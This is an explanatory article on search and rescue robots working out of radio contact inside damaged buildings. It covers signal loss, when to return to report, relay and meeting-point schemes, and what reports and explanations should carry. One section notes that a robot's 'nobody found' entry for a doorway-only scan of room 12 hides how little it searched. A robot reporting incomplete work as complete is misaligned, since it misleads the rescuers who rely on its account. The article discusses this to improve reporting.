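# Search and rescue robots working unsupervised inside a building while the operator waits outside

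## The setting: a robot searches inside while the operator waits outside

A search and rescue robot is a ground vehicle, drone or other machine that goes into a damaged or dangerous place to look for victims and hazards on behalf of human rescuers. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues with data up to 2006, dates the push to build such machines to 1995, the year of the Kobe earthquake and the Oklahoma City bombing. Usually an operator outside the building steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) and sees through its cameras. The radio link often fails inside a damaged building, but a robot with enough autonomy can then go on searching by itself. The operator learns what it found only later, through a report, which is a message listing what the robot detected, where and when. The incident commander, who runs the whole response, has to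 decide from that report where to send people.

### Twenty minutes in the east wing

In an invented example, a gas explosion has wrecked the east wing of an office building, rooms 7 to 14. Gas is still leaking, so everyone stays behind a cordon 200 metres away. The operator has a floor plan from before the explosion and tells a small tracked robot to search the eight rooms and return to the entrance within 20 minutes.

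The robot drives in. Its camera picture starts to freeze at minute 2 and stops at minute 3, when the robot passes behind a concrete lift shaft. From then on it navigates alone. It searches rooms 7 and 8, and at minute 7 it finds that the corridor, shown as open on the floor plan, is blocked by a fallen ceiling. It goes back into room 8 and finds a connecting door to room 9. Outside, at about the same time, an office worker tells the police that a colleague went to the archive, room 12, shortly before the explosion. The operator hears this a minute later but cannot relay it to the robot.

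At minute 11 the robot's thermal camera detects something warm moving under a table in room 10, and the robot stores the position. Room 11 is empty. In room 12 toppled shelves cover the floor, so the robot scans the room from the doorway, detects nobody and leaves. The door of room 13 does not open when the robot pushes it. At minute 15 the robot turns back to keep to its time limit, leaving room 14 unsearched. More plaster has fallen in room 9, which delays it by a minute. At minute 18 it reaches the entrance hall and the link comes back. The operator reads that there is probably a living person in room 10 and sees the entry "nobody found" for room 12.

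The length of this run is realistic. According to Murphy and colleagues, a ground robot working underground makes three or four runs of around 20 minutes in a shift of 12 to 14 hours. Unsupervised searching is less established. In *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, Schneider and Wildermuth (2016) knew of only experimental systems that search a whole area alone, and rescuers at real disasters have mostly controlled the robot directly.

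### Why people stay out and radio does not get through

In late 2024 a fire at a German chemical plant left a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Field* how their team sent a robot to open a valve there while people stayed about 200 metres away. Turning the valve might have set off the gas. Parts of the upper floor might have collapsed, and the air might have contained hydrochloric acid.

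In the manual of FIRESCOPE (2014), California's programme for coordinating its fire agencies, the worst grade for a damaged building is "not safe for search or rescue operations". Remote search may still go ahead, at significant risk. If people do go in, the manual calls for safe havens and rapid ways out. The danger also changes during the search. *Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control* (2025), a paper on planning for teams of rescue robots, notes that continuing structural damage can close the route a robot used to enter.

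The same walls also weaken radio signals. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured this loss in buildings due for demolition. For *Radio Propagation Measurements During a Building Collapse*, Holloway, Koepke and colleagues put transmitters in a 14-storey apartment block near New Orleans and recorded their signals from outside before, during and after the implosion. The standing building weakened the signal by as much as 50 decibels, so as little as one hundred-thousandth of the power arrived. With most of the building lying on top of the transmitters, the loss was between 50 and 70 decibels, and a 70-decibel loss leaves one ten-millionth of the power. At some spots, however, the loss fell after the collapse, so an operator can hardly predict from a floor plan where contact will end and where it will return. *Propagation Measurements Before, During, and After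 the Collapse* (Holloway, Koepke and colleagues, 2014) reports the group's measurements in three large structures at six frequencies from about 50 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz, near the bands that emergency services and mobile phones use.

Brick walls reinforced with steel had a similar effect at the chemical plant. The team placed two repeaters on the roofs of neighbouring buildings, which carried basic video and steering commands over the manufacturer's own radio. The fire brigade had planned to fly a drone indoors for a second view of the valve, but broke off the flight because the radio did not reach far enough into the building. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had also built a sensor box with mapping and exploration software that could have made the robot less dependent on the radio link. They removed the box before the mission, partly because it was not sealed against acid and water and partly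 because it needed a Wi-Fi link that they could not set up over that distance in the time they had.

A cable avoids the radio problem, but fibre-optic tethers are fragile and tangle, sometimes with the safety rope that holds the robot on a vertical drop. At the World Trade Center in 2001, each tether needed a person to manage it, though Murphy and colleagues report that 54% of that handling was useful because it moved the robot to a better position or recovered it afterwards. One robot there worked without a cable. It sent back black frames for 1 minute 40 seconds of a 7-minute run, then lost contact, and its operators had to abandon it.

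The other remedy is a relay, which is a radio node or a second robot placed so that messages can hop from the searching robot to the operator. Schneider and Wildermuth think a team of robots could form such a chain by itself, provided its members stay within range of one another. But they also require a continuous, low-latency, normally high-bandwidth link, whatever the robot's degree of autonomy. That would be hard to achieve inside buildings, where they call wireless contact very problematical.

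When no communication chain holds, a person has to go to the robot or the robot has to carry its information back. In a disaster exercise that *Strengthening Multi-Robot Systems for SAR* (2025) describes, the coordinator at the command post lost the camera feeds once a ground robot entered an area without communication. A responder beside the robot then had to press a "follow me" button on its front, which works only if a person can stand there. *BodyGuards* (2026) develops the other approach, in which the robot brings the information back, for robots that escort a person through unknown terrain. That person is harder to find than an operator who stays at the cordon. They don't know that a robot is on its way with news, so the robot has to choose a meeting place on the route they already plan to take.

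### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Hobbs and Li (2023) define the terms in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. A person *in the loop* approves every action before the machine carries it out; in teleoperation, the person also steers each movement. A person *on the loop* receives status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts on its own. When the person is *out of the loop*, the machine observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. Hobbs and Li think this may suit situations where regular communication is not possible.

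Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise these labels in *Humanwashing*, objecting that people use "human in the loop" to make automated decisions sound safe without saying what the human does. Their main target is software that makes decisions about people, and they accept that in robotics the loop is real, since sensor data flow one way and commands flow back. But they distinguish a control loop, through which a person can change what the machine does, from an information loop, through which a person only learns what is going on. In the invented mission, the operator loses both at minute 3. The operator learns what happened from the report at minute 18 but can no longer change it. A second run might let the robot look behind the shelves it failed to check at minute 13, if the gas, the battery and the victim's condition allow one.

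An operator can be out of the loop because they are busy, not only because the connection is down. In *Plan or not*, a simulated search experiment from 2014, the robot beeped after every action and waited 10 seconds for the participant to choose the next one. If the participant didn't choose, one version of the robot carried out the next step of its own plan. Participants also had to solve spatial puzzles, which stood in for an operator's other duties. With that version, a participant who spent 11 seconds on a puzzle after the beep had no say in the next step, even though the connection was perfect.

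Murphy and colleagues cite studies in which only 44% of the operator's activities inside collapsed buildings directly involved navigation, so a robot that drives itself relieves the operator of less than half the job. Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), who held focus groups with eight police officers in Virginia, note in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* that earlier research found the effort of watching several robots often cancels the efficiency they bring. A robot can go unsupervised because its connection fails or because the operator is attending to something else. A relay fixes only the first problem, and an extra video stream may even take attention away from the robot that needs it. A screen that shows a working connection can also lead an incident commander to assume that somebody is watching.

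### What the robot knows and what the operator knows

Once contact ends, the robot and the operator start to gather different information. Information asymmetry means that each has information about the task that the other lacks. For the robot, having information means only that it has stored the data and can plan with them. In the example, the robot has information from minute 7 that the corridor is impassable. From minute 8, the operator knows that a man may be in room 12. The operator's information is more valuable because it would have changed the search.

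The experiment in *Plan or not* had the same structure. The participant and the robot both began with the floor plan of an undamaged office building. One minute into the run, the experimenters told the participant which doors might be blocked, as if this information came from surveillance cameras or other operators. The robot could find this out only by pushing a door and failing to open it. Rescuers also know things about the victim. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), on drones that search together with emergency crews, gives the example of a responder who knows that the missing person wears a red sweater or that witnesses have seen the person in a certain part of the area. A drone's vision software and route planner can use both facts once somebody enters them.

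Some of the gap would remain even if every message got through. Kruijff's *Achieving Common Ground under Asymmetric Agency and Social Sentience in Communication* starts from the observation that robots and humans experience reality differently because they have different bodies and sensors. He illustrates this with an invented dialogue set at a real damaged church in northern Italy. A human mentions a rubble pile in front of the robot, and the robot answers that it can see "some rubble". The answer is deliberately vague because the robot has detected something that could count as rubble but has no grounds for claiming it is the pile the human means. The same caution applies to the "warm shape" in room 10.

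The robot and operator need not share everything they know. *Plan or not* considers some difference in what the two know desirable, since a person doesn't need to know how many rooms the robot crossed to reach the one that matters. Bandwidth is also limited, and Murphy and colleagues warn that in realistic exercises, responders' improvised networks soon fill up, with nothing to give urgent messages priority over trivial ones. Messages also take time to read, and Zhou and colleagues note from earlier work that more detail on a display can make people more accurate but slower.

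Silence has a price too. Kruijff argues that a robot acting alone has all the more reason to keep people informed, because people who lose track of it lose trust in it and go back to teleoperation when they can. A sensible test for any item is whether the operator or the incident commander would act differently on hearing it. The detour through room 8 passes, because rescuers will need that route. A moment in room 7 when the robot's tracks slipped does not. (Model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting only the parts of the operator's picture that make it look wrong, is one formal version of this selection.)

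### Hidden facts and hidden actions

The operator at the cordon does not know what is in room 12 or whether the robot searched it properly. A careful search of an empty room and a glance through its doorway can both produce the report "nobody found". Economists distinguish between hidden facts, such as what is in the room, and hidden actions, such as how the robot searched it, whenever one party works for another out of sight. The distinction is useful here because better sensors help reveal what is in the room but may not show the operator whether the robot searched it properly.

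Human rescuers also use "searched" to mean different things. NAPSG's *SARCOP v10 Data Dictionary* (2025) defines the entries on a shared digital map for American search teams. It defines a primary search as a quick look at the places likely to hold victims. A low-coverage secondary search systematically covers every room, path and void, and a high-coverage one also removes the collapsed debris layer by layer. By default, a search "of any type" that finds no victims is marked on the map as complete, with no follow-up needed. If the operator enters the robot's scan of room 12 this way, the map will show that nobody needs to go back.

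Murphy and colleagues explain that when a team finds any sign of a survivor, a second team verifies it before anyone starts to dig. This routine check catches false alarms but not missed victims, because a second team isn't called to a room where the first found no sign of life.

Under the FIRESCOPE rules, a searcher paints a single slash on entering a room and adds a second stroke to make an X only after finishing the search, so an abandoned search leaves a visible trace. A robot can leave a trace by recording its path, the time it spent in each room and what its sensors covered. This record would show the operator that the robot never went past the door of room 12, but it would still come from the robot, whose account is in question.

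### What a report has to carry

The marking rules are also the best guide to what rescuers expect to read. At the main entrance, the FIRESCOPE mark gives the team, the date, the times of entry and exit, the hazards inside and the number of living and dead victims still there. A circle on a single slash shows that the team left before the search was complete. The stricter rules of the United Nations' advisory group for international rescue teams, INSARAG (2020), allow a team to paint "Clear" only after the most thorough level of search has established that no casualty remains, living or dead. In one of the group's examples, a debris pile gets the mark after machinery has turned it over, so a robot that only looks in from a doorway cannot meet that standard.

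A report of a victim needs to include a degree of certainty. NAPSG separates "victim detected", a potential survivor indicated by a dog, a listening device or a tip, from "victim confirmed", which requires definite visual, audible or physical evidence. Heat and movement under a table count as a detection. The victim's location matters as much as the certainty. Murphy and colleagues write that the location is more useful to the people who have to dig than knowing only that there is a survivor, and that the robot's path and the kind of rubble along it are more useful still.

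A report that met these demands for the east wing would look like this:

| Place | Entry | Ground for it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms 7, 8, 9, 11 | Searched, nobody found | Robot covered the whole floor | None for now |
| Room 10 | Victim detected, minute 11 | Heat and movement under a table | Confirm, then rescue |
| Room 12 | Searched in part | Scan from the doorway; shelves hid the floor | Search again, since a man may be there |
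| Room 13 | Could not be reached | Door did not give | Other tools or another way in |
| Room 14 | Not searched | Time limit | Send the robot back |
| Corridor beyond room 8 | Blocked, minute 7 | Fallen ceiling | Go through room 8 |

"Nobody found" would be true of seven of the eight rooms, but only four of those were searched and empty. The other three each call for a different decision. In the paint system, a bare door shows that nobody entered the room, but an operator who cannot see the door needs to be told. Kruijff proposes a related distinction for the robot's own reasoning, between what it assumes without evidence and what it has grounds to rule out. For example, the robot can only assume that nobody lies behind the shelves in room 12, and if it stores this as an assumption, it can report it as one.

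Each finding also needs a timestamp. At minute 18 the operator reads about a person who moved at minute 11, in a building where plaster was still falling at minute 16. Schneider and Wildermuth describe two ways for an autonomous robot to report what it finds. It can stop and alert the operator at the first find, which they think suits a search for survivors, or it can cover the whole area and then hand over a map. In room 10 the robot had no link, so it couldn't alert the operator from there. If it had turned back at once, the operator would have known of the victim at about minute 13 instead of minute 18, but the robot would not have had even its limited look at rooms 11 and 12.

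## Models of when the robot should break off to report

The robot in the east wing detected someone in room 10. Whether it should have turned back immediately to report depends on how far away radio contact was, how much searching remained and how many more victims it could expect to find. Researchers have mostly studied this choice for teams of robots that map a building together, but the calculation is simplest for a single robot.

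### Return now or search on

Suppose a robot finds a victim at minute 10 of a mission, when it is 6 minutes' drive from radio contact and has 20 minutes of searching left. If it returns at once, the operator hears of the victim at minute 16. The robot then needs 6 minutes to drive back, 20 to finish searching and 6 to return again, so it reports anything else it finds at minute 48. If it finishes searching before it returns, it starts back at minute 30 and reports everything at minute 36.

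Returning now brings the first report forward by 20 minutes and delays every later one by 12. If a minute of delay counts the same for every victim, returning is better when the expected number of further victims is below 20/12, or about 1.7. The robot should therefore go back after finding one person in a nearly empty office, but keep searching in a school where a whole class is missing.

This assumes that the search also ends 6 minutes from contact. More generally, if contact is d minutes away now and will be e minutes away at the end of a search that lasts another S minutes, returning now gets the known victim reported S + e − d minutes sooner but delays the report of each later victim by 2d minutes. The threshold is therefore (S + e − d)/2d. It rises to about 2.2 if the search ends deeper in the building, 12 minutes from contact, and falls to about 1.2 if the search ends at an exit with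 good reception.

In room 10, the robot was 2 minutes from contact, but it searched for 4 more minutes and then took 3 to return. That gives a threshold of 5/4, so turning back would have been right unless the robot could expect more than 1.25 victims in the remaining rooms. Finishing the search afterwards would have overrun the 20-minute limit by 2 minutes. The formula also leaves out what the robot could learn from the operator, who could have told it at minute 13 about the man in room 12.

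A robot disabled before it returns cannot report what it has found. Suppose that each minute out of contact carries a 1% chance of permanently disabling the robot. The first find then has a 94% chance of reaching the operator if the robot returns at once and a 77% chance if it searches on. Returning at once lowers the chance for later finds from 77% to 68%, because the extra round trip exposes the robot for 38 minutes instead of 26. To weigh these probabilities against the delays, someone has to decide how much harm a lost report does. If rescuers will reach every room themselves by minute 120, a lost report is equivalent to one delivered at minute 120, and the threshold for searching on rises from 1.7 to about 2.1 further victims. With a 3% chance of loss per minute, the threshold is a little over 3.

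A steady danger favours reporting early, but a danger on the route itself favours waiting. If the only threat is a sagging ceiling near the entrance, the robot has to pass under it once to report its first find, however long it stays inside. Reporting early adds two more crossings, one back in and one out again.

Gregory, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Experiments Toward the Application of Multi-Robot Systems to Disaster-Relief Scenarios*, met the same choice in the field. At the US Army Research Laboratory they modelled the problem as a tour of sites with a cap on how much a robot may collect per trip, so that it brings its information back before this goes out of date. Then they sent two robots around a test site 175 metres square for 20 minutes at a time, partly out of radio range. The operators marked places to photograph and a safe region where reception was known to be good. If the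 robot could not reach a place, or had photographed them all, it drove to the safe region and sent its pictures. (Robots in an underground contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, also drove back to upload data.)

One operator gave the robot a long list of places for each trip. The other gave it only one or two, which put fewer pictures at risk but took more of the operator's attention. The second operator's robot permanently lost contact in the last trial. In an earlier trial, it had passed within 2 metres of the radio beacon representing an injured person without photographing the person, a miss that no return schedule could have fixed.

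The calculation above compares only returning now with returning at the end, but a robot could also search the next two rooms and then return. Becker, Carlin and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* that the exact value of communicating is too hard to compute, so planners commonly assume that the present moment is the only chance to communicate. The paper identifies situations in which this shortcut performs poorly. It would probably perform poorly for a robot about to pass a window with good reception.

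### Fixed times, fixed areas and ratios

The simplest rule sets a fixed time between contacts. The operator then knows when silence is a bad sign, but the robot has less time to search the deeper it goes. With a limit of 15 minutes, it can search for 11 minutes if it is working 2 minutes from where it can make contact, but for only 3 if it is 6 minutes away. Spirin (2016), in *Multi-Agent Exploration of Indoor Environments Under Limited Communication Constraints*, objects that an operator may not know in advance what the limit should be, or how it should grow as the robot gets deeper. Returning after a fixed amount of new floor, say every 10 square metres, has a similar fault, since each report takes more travel than the last.

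Under Spirin's own rule, the robot estimates how much area the operator's base station already has mapped and divides this by the same area plus any new area the robot has found. The robot turns back when this ratio falls below a target between 0 and 1, which the operator sets according to how much they prefer some news now to more news later. With a target of 0 the robot never makes a trip just to report, and with a target of 1 it reports after every discovery. With a target of 0.7, it turns back after finding about 43 new square metres if the base station has 100 mapped, or about 430 if the base station has 1,000 mapped.

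In a simulated corridor folded into 144 small rooms, a lone robot explored to the far end before turning back, and the base station had less than 5% of the map until time step 1,023. With two robots following the ratio rule, target ratios between 0.2 and 0.7 gave the most consistently good results. Above 0.7, the exploring robot spent too much time on floor it had already covered. These simulations measured floor area, and a victim takes up very little floor. Spirin allows other measures of usefulness in place of area, but someone would then have to decide how much finding a victim should count relative to exploring a square metre of floor.

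*Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) presents a method closer to the calculation above. At scheduled moments, each robot estimates how far it would have to travel to a known communication point and how much it could explore along the way, and it goes only if the trip is worthwhile. In simulation, this cut exploration time by up to 23% compared with existing strategies. However, exploration time differs from the time the operator waits to hear of a victim, and a method can shorten one by lengthening the other.

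### Explorers, relays and meeting points

With two robots, one can search while the other carries the findings back. De Hoog, Cameron and Visser proposed this division into explorers and relays in *Role-Based Autonomous Multi-Robot Exploration*, and their *Autonomous Multi-Robot Exploration in Communication-Limited Environments* (2010) describes the procedure. When explorer and relay meet, they merge their maps and agree on the next meeting point. The relay drives to the base station, delivers the map and sets out again. Both robots use the same route planner, so the explorer can calculate how long the relay will take and turn back just in time to meet it.

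Spirin worked out how an explorer and its relay advance along a corridor. Suppose both robots move at the same speed, meet at distance a from the base station, and agree to meet next at distance b. The relay travels a back to the base station and b out again. Meanwhile the explorer drives on to some distance c and returns to b, so (c − a) + (c − b) = a + b, which gives c = a + b. If the robots always use the turning point c as the meeting point after b, each meeting point is the sum of the previous two, which produces the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21.

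The operator then waits about 1.6 times as long for each report as for the one before. Whenever the explorer turns back, the base station has about 62% of the information the explorer has. If the explorer moves more slowly over unknown ground than the relay does over known ground, as in Spirin's simulation, the figure rises only to about 66%.

De Hoog and colleagues at first put meetings at the farthest point the explorer had reached, which worked badly when that point lay behind a door or in the corner of a room. They now pick junctions, where radio reaches farther, near the place the explorer will search next. They also let two robots that meet swap roles if exchanging destinations would shorten the longer of their two journeys. On the floor plan of a library, five explorers with five relays covered the building at least as fast as ten robots that all explored, and they kept the base station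 better informed. The ten explorers wasted effort searching areas that others had already covered.

A central planner doesn't have to give robots fixed roles. The planner in *Intermittent Connectivity for Exploration in Communication-Constrained Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) makes one plan to send robots to the edge of the known area and another to get the new information back to a fixed base station.

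### Radios left behind and messages worth sending

Relays can also be small fixed radios that the robot drops on its way in, each before the signal fades. To report, the robot then only has to drive to the nearest one. If dropped radios brought contact in the example from 6 minutes away to 2, returning early would delay each later find by 4 minutes instead of 12, and the threshold would rise from 1.7 further victims to 5. The supply of radios limits the chain's reach, and a single ceiling collapse can break it.

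The survey *Multirobot Exploration of Communication-Restricted Environments*, by Amigoni, Banfi and Basilico, describes a design in which drones explore until their batteries are nearly empty, then land and serve as fixed relays for the others. It also notes that robots may be unable to reach parts of a building if they must all stay connected all the time.

A robot can sometimes report without coming all the way back. *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026) compares ways for a scout drone to pass on its data, including by radio through openings the drone can't fit through. The slowest method required a full meeting for every transmission. The method that adapts transmission to the radio conditions did best. With 10 megabytes to send at a Y-shaped junction, it finished exploring 23.7% faster on average than the alternatives.

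When contact is brief, the robot also has to decide what to send first, and it can rank messages by their value per bit. Suppose it has 30 seconds at 100 kilobits per second, enough to send 375 kilobytes. A victim's position, with a time and a degree of certainty, takes 1 kilobyte. A thermal picture takes 200, a map of the wing 300 and a video of the whole run 50,000. The position ranks first under almost any valuation. The robot can then send the picture or the map but not both, and the choice depends on whether the operator needs to confirm the victim or find a way in. The values also depend on one another, since a position is of little use to an operator whose map lacks the room.

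*Advancing Robot Autonomy for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2023), a thesis, reviews several ways to set the value of a message. A planner can base this on the type of message, how much better the receiver is expected to do after getting it, or its likely effect on what the receiver does next. The last method comes closest to what an incident commander needs. Some of the work reviewed assumes that every message arrives. A robot inside a damaged building can't rely on this, so it should keep a find at the top of its list until the operator's equipment confirms receipt.

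### A limit on the age of the operator's map

*iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the operator set a maximum age for the map. If the limit is 120 seconds, anything a robot maps must reach the operator within that time. The operator can also name an area to search first, or ask to move to another place in the explored part of the building.

The robots form a ring in which each arranges meetings only with its two neighbours. At every meeting, the pair merge their maps and exchange their plans, the operator's requests and a list showing how recent the operator's information about each robot is. They divide the unexplored edges of the map between them and schedule their next meeting to let them visit as many of these edges as possible, while leaving enough time for one of them to reach the operator from that meeting before the oldest information expires. For example, if information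 expires after 120 seconds and the operator's oldest information dates from second 200, a robot must reach the operator by second 320. If the drive from the meeting place takes 50 seconds, the two must meet by second 270. They drop the edges that take longest to visit until the plan fits, and if even a direct drive to the meeting would be too late, one of them visits the operator first.

Because information travels around the ring, one returning robot can report for the whole team. Tian and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the age limit, provided the robots can predict their travel times.

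The limit restricts how far the robots can go. A lone robot has to spend half its time coming back. For N robots with top speed v, radio range r and age limit T, the greatest distance they can explore from a stationary operator is at most

(1 − 1/2^N) × T × v + N × r.

A lone robot moving at half a metre per second under a 120-second reporting limit can reach 30 metres plus its radio range. Adding robots can increase the 30 metres, but never to 60. In a simulated office of 50 by 30 metres, six robots whose radios worked only within 3.5 metres and in direct view mapped 53% of the floor under a 120-second limit. Under a 240-second limit they mapped all of it, but the operator heard from them only four times in almost 13 minutes. The operator's map was at most 118 seconds old in the first case and 227 seconds old in the second.

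An operator's request for a particular area made a large difference to when the team searched it. With three robots, one operator asked for the far lower corner of the office, and the team finished it after 341 seconds. When another operator asked for a different corner first, the team didn't reach the lower one until 502 seconds. The office worker's tip about room 12 could have led to such a request if any robot had come back to collect it.

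Tian and colleagues compared iHERO with simpler methods, first in simulation with four robots and a 150-second limit, then in a real office of 25 by 20 metres with four small wheeled robots and a 120-second limit. One of the simpler methods, adapted from *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration* (2023), splits the robots into subgroups that share maps only among themselves. The table shows the share of the building mapped, with the number of visits to the operator in brackets.

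| Method | Cave (simulated) | Small office (simulated) | Large office (simulated) | Real office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iHERO, operator moves | 100% (4.3) | 100% (3.7) | 100% (5.3) | 100% (3) |
| iHERO, operator stays put | 91.5% (4.7) | 77.3% (5.3) | 69.5% (5.7) | 93.5% (4) |
| The same robot always returns | 86.4% (6.0) | 71.1% (11.7) | 65.7% (6.3) | 91.6% (4) |
| No changes of plan between meetings | 74.8% (5.7) | 74.9% (5.7) | 62.5% (6.3) | 88.1% (6) |
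| Subgroups | 74.7% (10.7) | 84.7% (10.7) | 62.3% (13.7) | 92.3% (8) |
| Each robot on its own | 67.9% (16.0) | 70.6% (16.0) | 63.6% (16.0) | 85.2% (10) |

The scores in the first row are perfect because the operator walked into the explored part of the building, which nobody at a cordon can do. The second row applies to a rescue run from outside. In that row, iHERO scores lower than the subgroups in the small office and about one percentage point higher in the real one. Its clearer advantage is that it needs at most about half as many visits to the operator as the subgroups do. In the real test, the operator was an expert in robotics, and the map was never more than 102 seconds old.

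For a rescue team, the bigger weakness is that iHERO plans for mapped area and has no rule that makes a robot leave early to report an urgent find. A find made just after a robot has reported can therefore wait almost the full age limit. An age limit is also no reason to delete old information, since *Communication strategies for environment exploration* (2025) reports that discarding outdated information can make a team explore less efficiently.

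### A relay chain for live help

For some finds, the operator needs a live picture as well as a report. The robot in the east wing pushed the door of room 13 and gave up, but an operator with a live picture might have tried the handle side or a harder push. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to provide that picture. Its robots normally explore in a ring, as in iHERO, and at least one of them, the messenger, visits the operator within every set period. This guarantee is weaker than iHERO's because it limits the time between visits, not the age of all the information the messenger brings.

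When a robot needs help, its request travels around the ring until a messenger delivers it. The messenger computes the shortest path between the operator and that robot and marks relay positions along it, spaced as far apart as the predicted radio quality allows. It assigns the next robots in the ring to these positions so that all of them are filled as soon as possible. The remaining robots form a smaller ring and keep exploring. Once the relay chain is in place, it carries video to the operator and steering commands to the robot. Afterwards, the relay robots rejoin the ring or go straight to the next request.

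In a simulated cave of 65 by 57 metres, eight robots completed all five requests for help and delivered the full map in 1,571 seconds. Requests took an average of 304 seconds from discovery to completion. A version that explored first and helped afterwards was nearly as fast overall, at 1,647 seconds, but its requests took an average of 894 seconds. The mission lasted 3,105 seconds when the operator walked to each robot instead of using a chain, and 2,792 seconds when relay robots had to rejoin the ring between requests. When the operator stayed in one place, the team completed only 60% of the requests, because eight robots could not form a chain long enough to reach the other two.

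That last result matters most at a cordon. The simulated radios reached 5 metres with a clear line of sight, so longer-range radios would reduce the number of robots needed, but the method again worked partly because the operator was free to walk in. The hardware test did not compare the method with others. In an office of 35 by 20 metres, three robots had formed a chain by 294 seconds, after the operator moved closer so that the chain needed one fewer relay. The operator then inspected one room by video and used the robot to push open the door of another, finishing at 523 seconds. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to several operators.

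### When radio range and meetings fail

Every plan that fixes a meeting place or relay post depends on predicting where radio will work. iHERO's simulations assumed a fixed range with a clear line of sight, which Tian and colleagues list as a limitation. *IR2* (2024) models connection by signal strength instead. Amigoni and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong and that planners therefore tend to use very cautious ones. These protect the link but make robots drive farther than they need to or use more relays. The measurements near New Orleans suggest that no model fitted beforehand will stay accurate through a collapse.

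Planned meetings also depend on every robot arriving. In iHERO, a robot waits at the meeting place for a set time, then treats its missing neighbour as failed and closes the ring without it. In a simulated cave, one robot failed at 110 seconds and its neighbour noticed at 172 seconds. Another failure, at 263 seconds, was not repaired until 398 seconds because word had to pass from robot to robot. The map can exceed its age limit during such repairs. Anything the failed robot recorded after its last contact is lost, including any victims it found.

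A robot may be late only because rubble has blocked its way. De Hoog and colleagues propose that both robots then use their shared map to work out the same substitute meeting point, or go to a backup they agreed on earlier. They had not tested this in a changing building when they published it. Spirin's simulations assume a static building and perfect knowledge of position, so they leave out the case where a robot arrives on time at the wrong place because its position estimate has drifted. iHERO does not cover the problem of merging maps that do not line up.

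A single robot has no neighbour to notice that it is missing. Spirin concedes that robots without appointments are harder to trace, because nobody knows when they should have appeared. Under the ratio rule, an operator who hears nothing for half an hour cannot tell whether the robot is still exploring its next 430 square metres or is stuck under a shelf. If a latest return time were agreed before the robot goes in, the operator would at least know when to start worrying, even if the robot otherwise decides when to come back by ratio or by expected victims.

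## Models of what the robot should explain

The robot in the east wing detoured through room 8 because a fallen ceiling blocked the corridor. When it regains contact, its recorded path shows the detour, but the operator's floor plan shows the corridor as open, so the detour looks like a navigation fault. An operator who believes it was a fault may distrust the rest of the report or send the robot straight back to the blocked corridor. The robot would prevent both by including one sentence about the fallen ceiling.

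A group at Arizona State University has developed a theory of how a robot could pick that sentence out of everything it has recorded. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out the core of the theory. The group's standard example closely resembles the east wing, with a human commander outside in the operator's role. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the theory on people in a mock-up of this setting.

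### The robot's model and the operator's model of the robot

In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) define a planning model by five parts: facts that can be true or false, actions, a starting state, a goal and the cost of each action. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, "drive from room 8 to room 9" requires the robot to be in room 8 and the way to be clear, and it makes "in room 9" true and "in room 8" false. A plan is a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if the plan does not work. For a rescue robot, the natural unit of cost is minutes.

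The robot has its own model of its task, R. The operator also has a model of that task, O, which includes where the robot starts, what it is supposed to achieve, what it can do and which routes are open. The book has a separate model for the operator's own goals and abilities, but it mostly treats the human as an observer and leaves that model aside.

The same plan can have different costs in R and O. Write cost(π, R) for the cost of plan π in the robot's model, and best(R) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A robot that plans well chooses π so that cost(π, R) = best(R). The plan looks wrong to the operator when

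cost(π, O) > best(O),

because the operator can then think of a cheaper one. Chakraborti and colleagues reason that the best possible plan needs no explanation for someone who has the same model and the same ability to plan. The second condition is a strong one, since people do not calculate optimal plans in their heads.

The robot can respond in two ways. It can choose an explicable plan, one that still works in R but whose cost in O is close to best(O). Or it can keep its plan and correct the operator's picture, which is model reconciliation. It then sends a set of corrections E such that

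cost(π, O + E) = best(O + E).

The robot's plan must be the best plan, or tied for best, in the operator's corrected picture. Every correction in E must also agree with the robot's own model, R, so the robot cannot justify a plan with a statement that R contradicts.

### Three routes and four changes

Suppose three routes lead to a room the robot has to search. On the operator's old map, routes A, B and C take 4, 5 and 6 minutes. Debris now blocks A and B. A staircase has also collapsed elsewhere, and a fire door in another wing has jammed, but neither change affects the three routes. The robot takes route C, which is the best plan in R. In O, route A is two minutes faster, so the robot seems to be wasting time.

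The simplest remedy is a *model patch*, in which the robot sends every difference between R and O (here, all four). In a *plan patch*, the robot sends only the differences that concern actions in its plan. Nothing along route C has changed, so the plan patch is empty and the operator is still puzzled. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that satisfies the condition above.

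| What the robot sends | Corrections | Best route on the operator's corrected map | Does C make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 0 | A, 4 minutes | No |
| "A is blocked" | 1 | B, 5 minutes | No |
| "B is blocked" | 1 | A, 4 minutes | No |
| "A and B are blocked" (minimally complete) | 2 | C, 6 minutes | Yes |
| All four changes (model patch) | 4 | C, 6 minutes | Yes |

A plan patch does better when the operator doubts that the plan can work. If the old map had shown route C as blocked, the patch would contain the correction "C is clear", but the operator would still ask why the robot ignored A and B. Chakraborti and colleagues make the general point that, in such a case, showing that a plan is possible is necessary but not sufficient to explain it.

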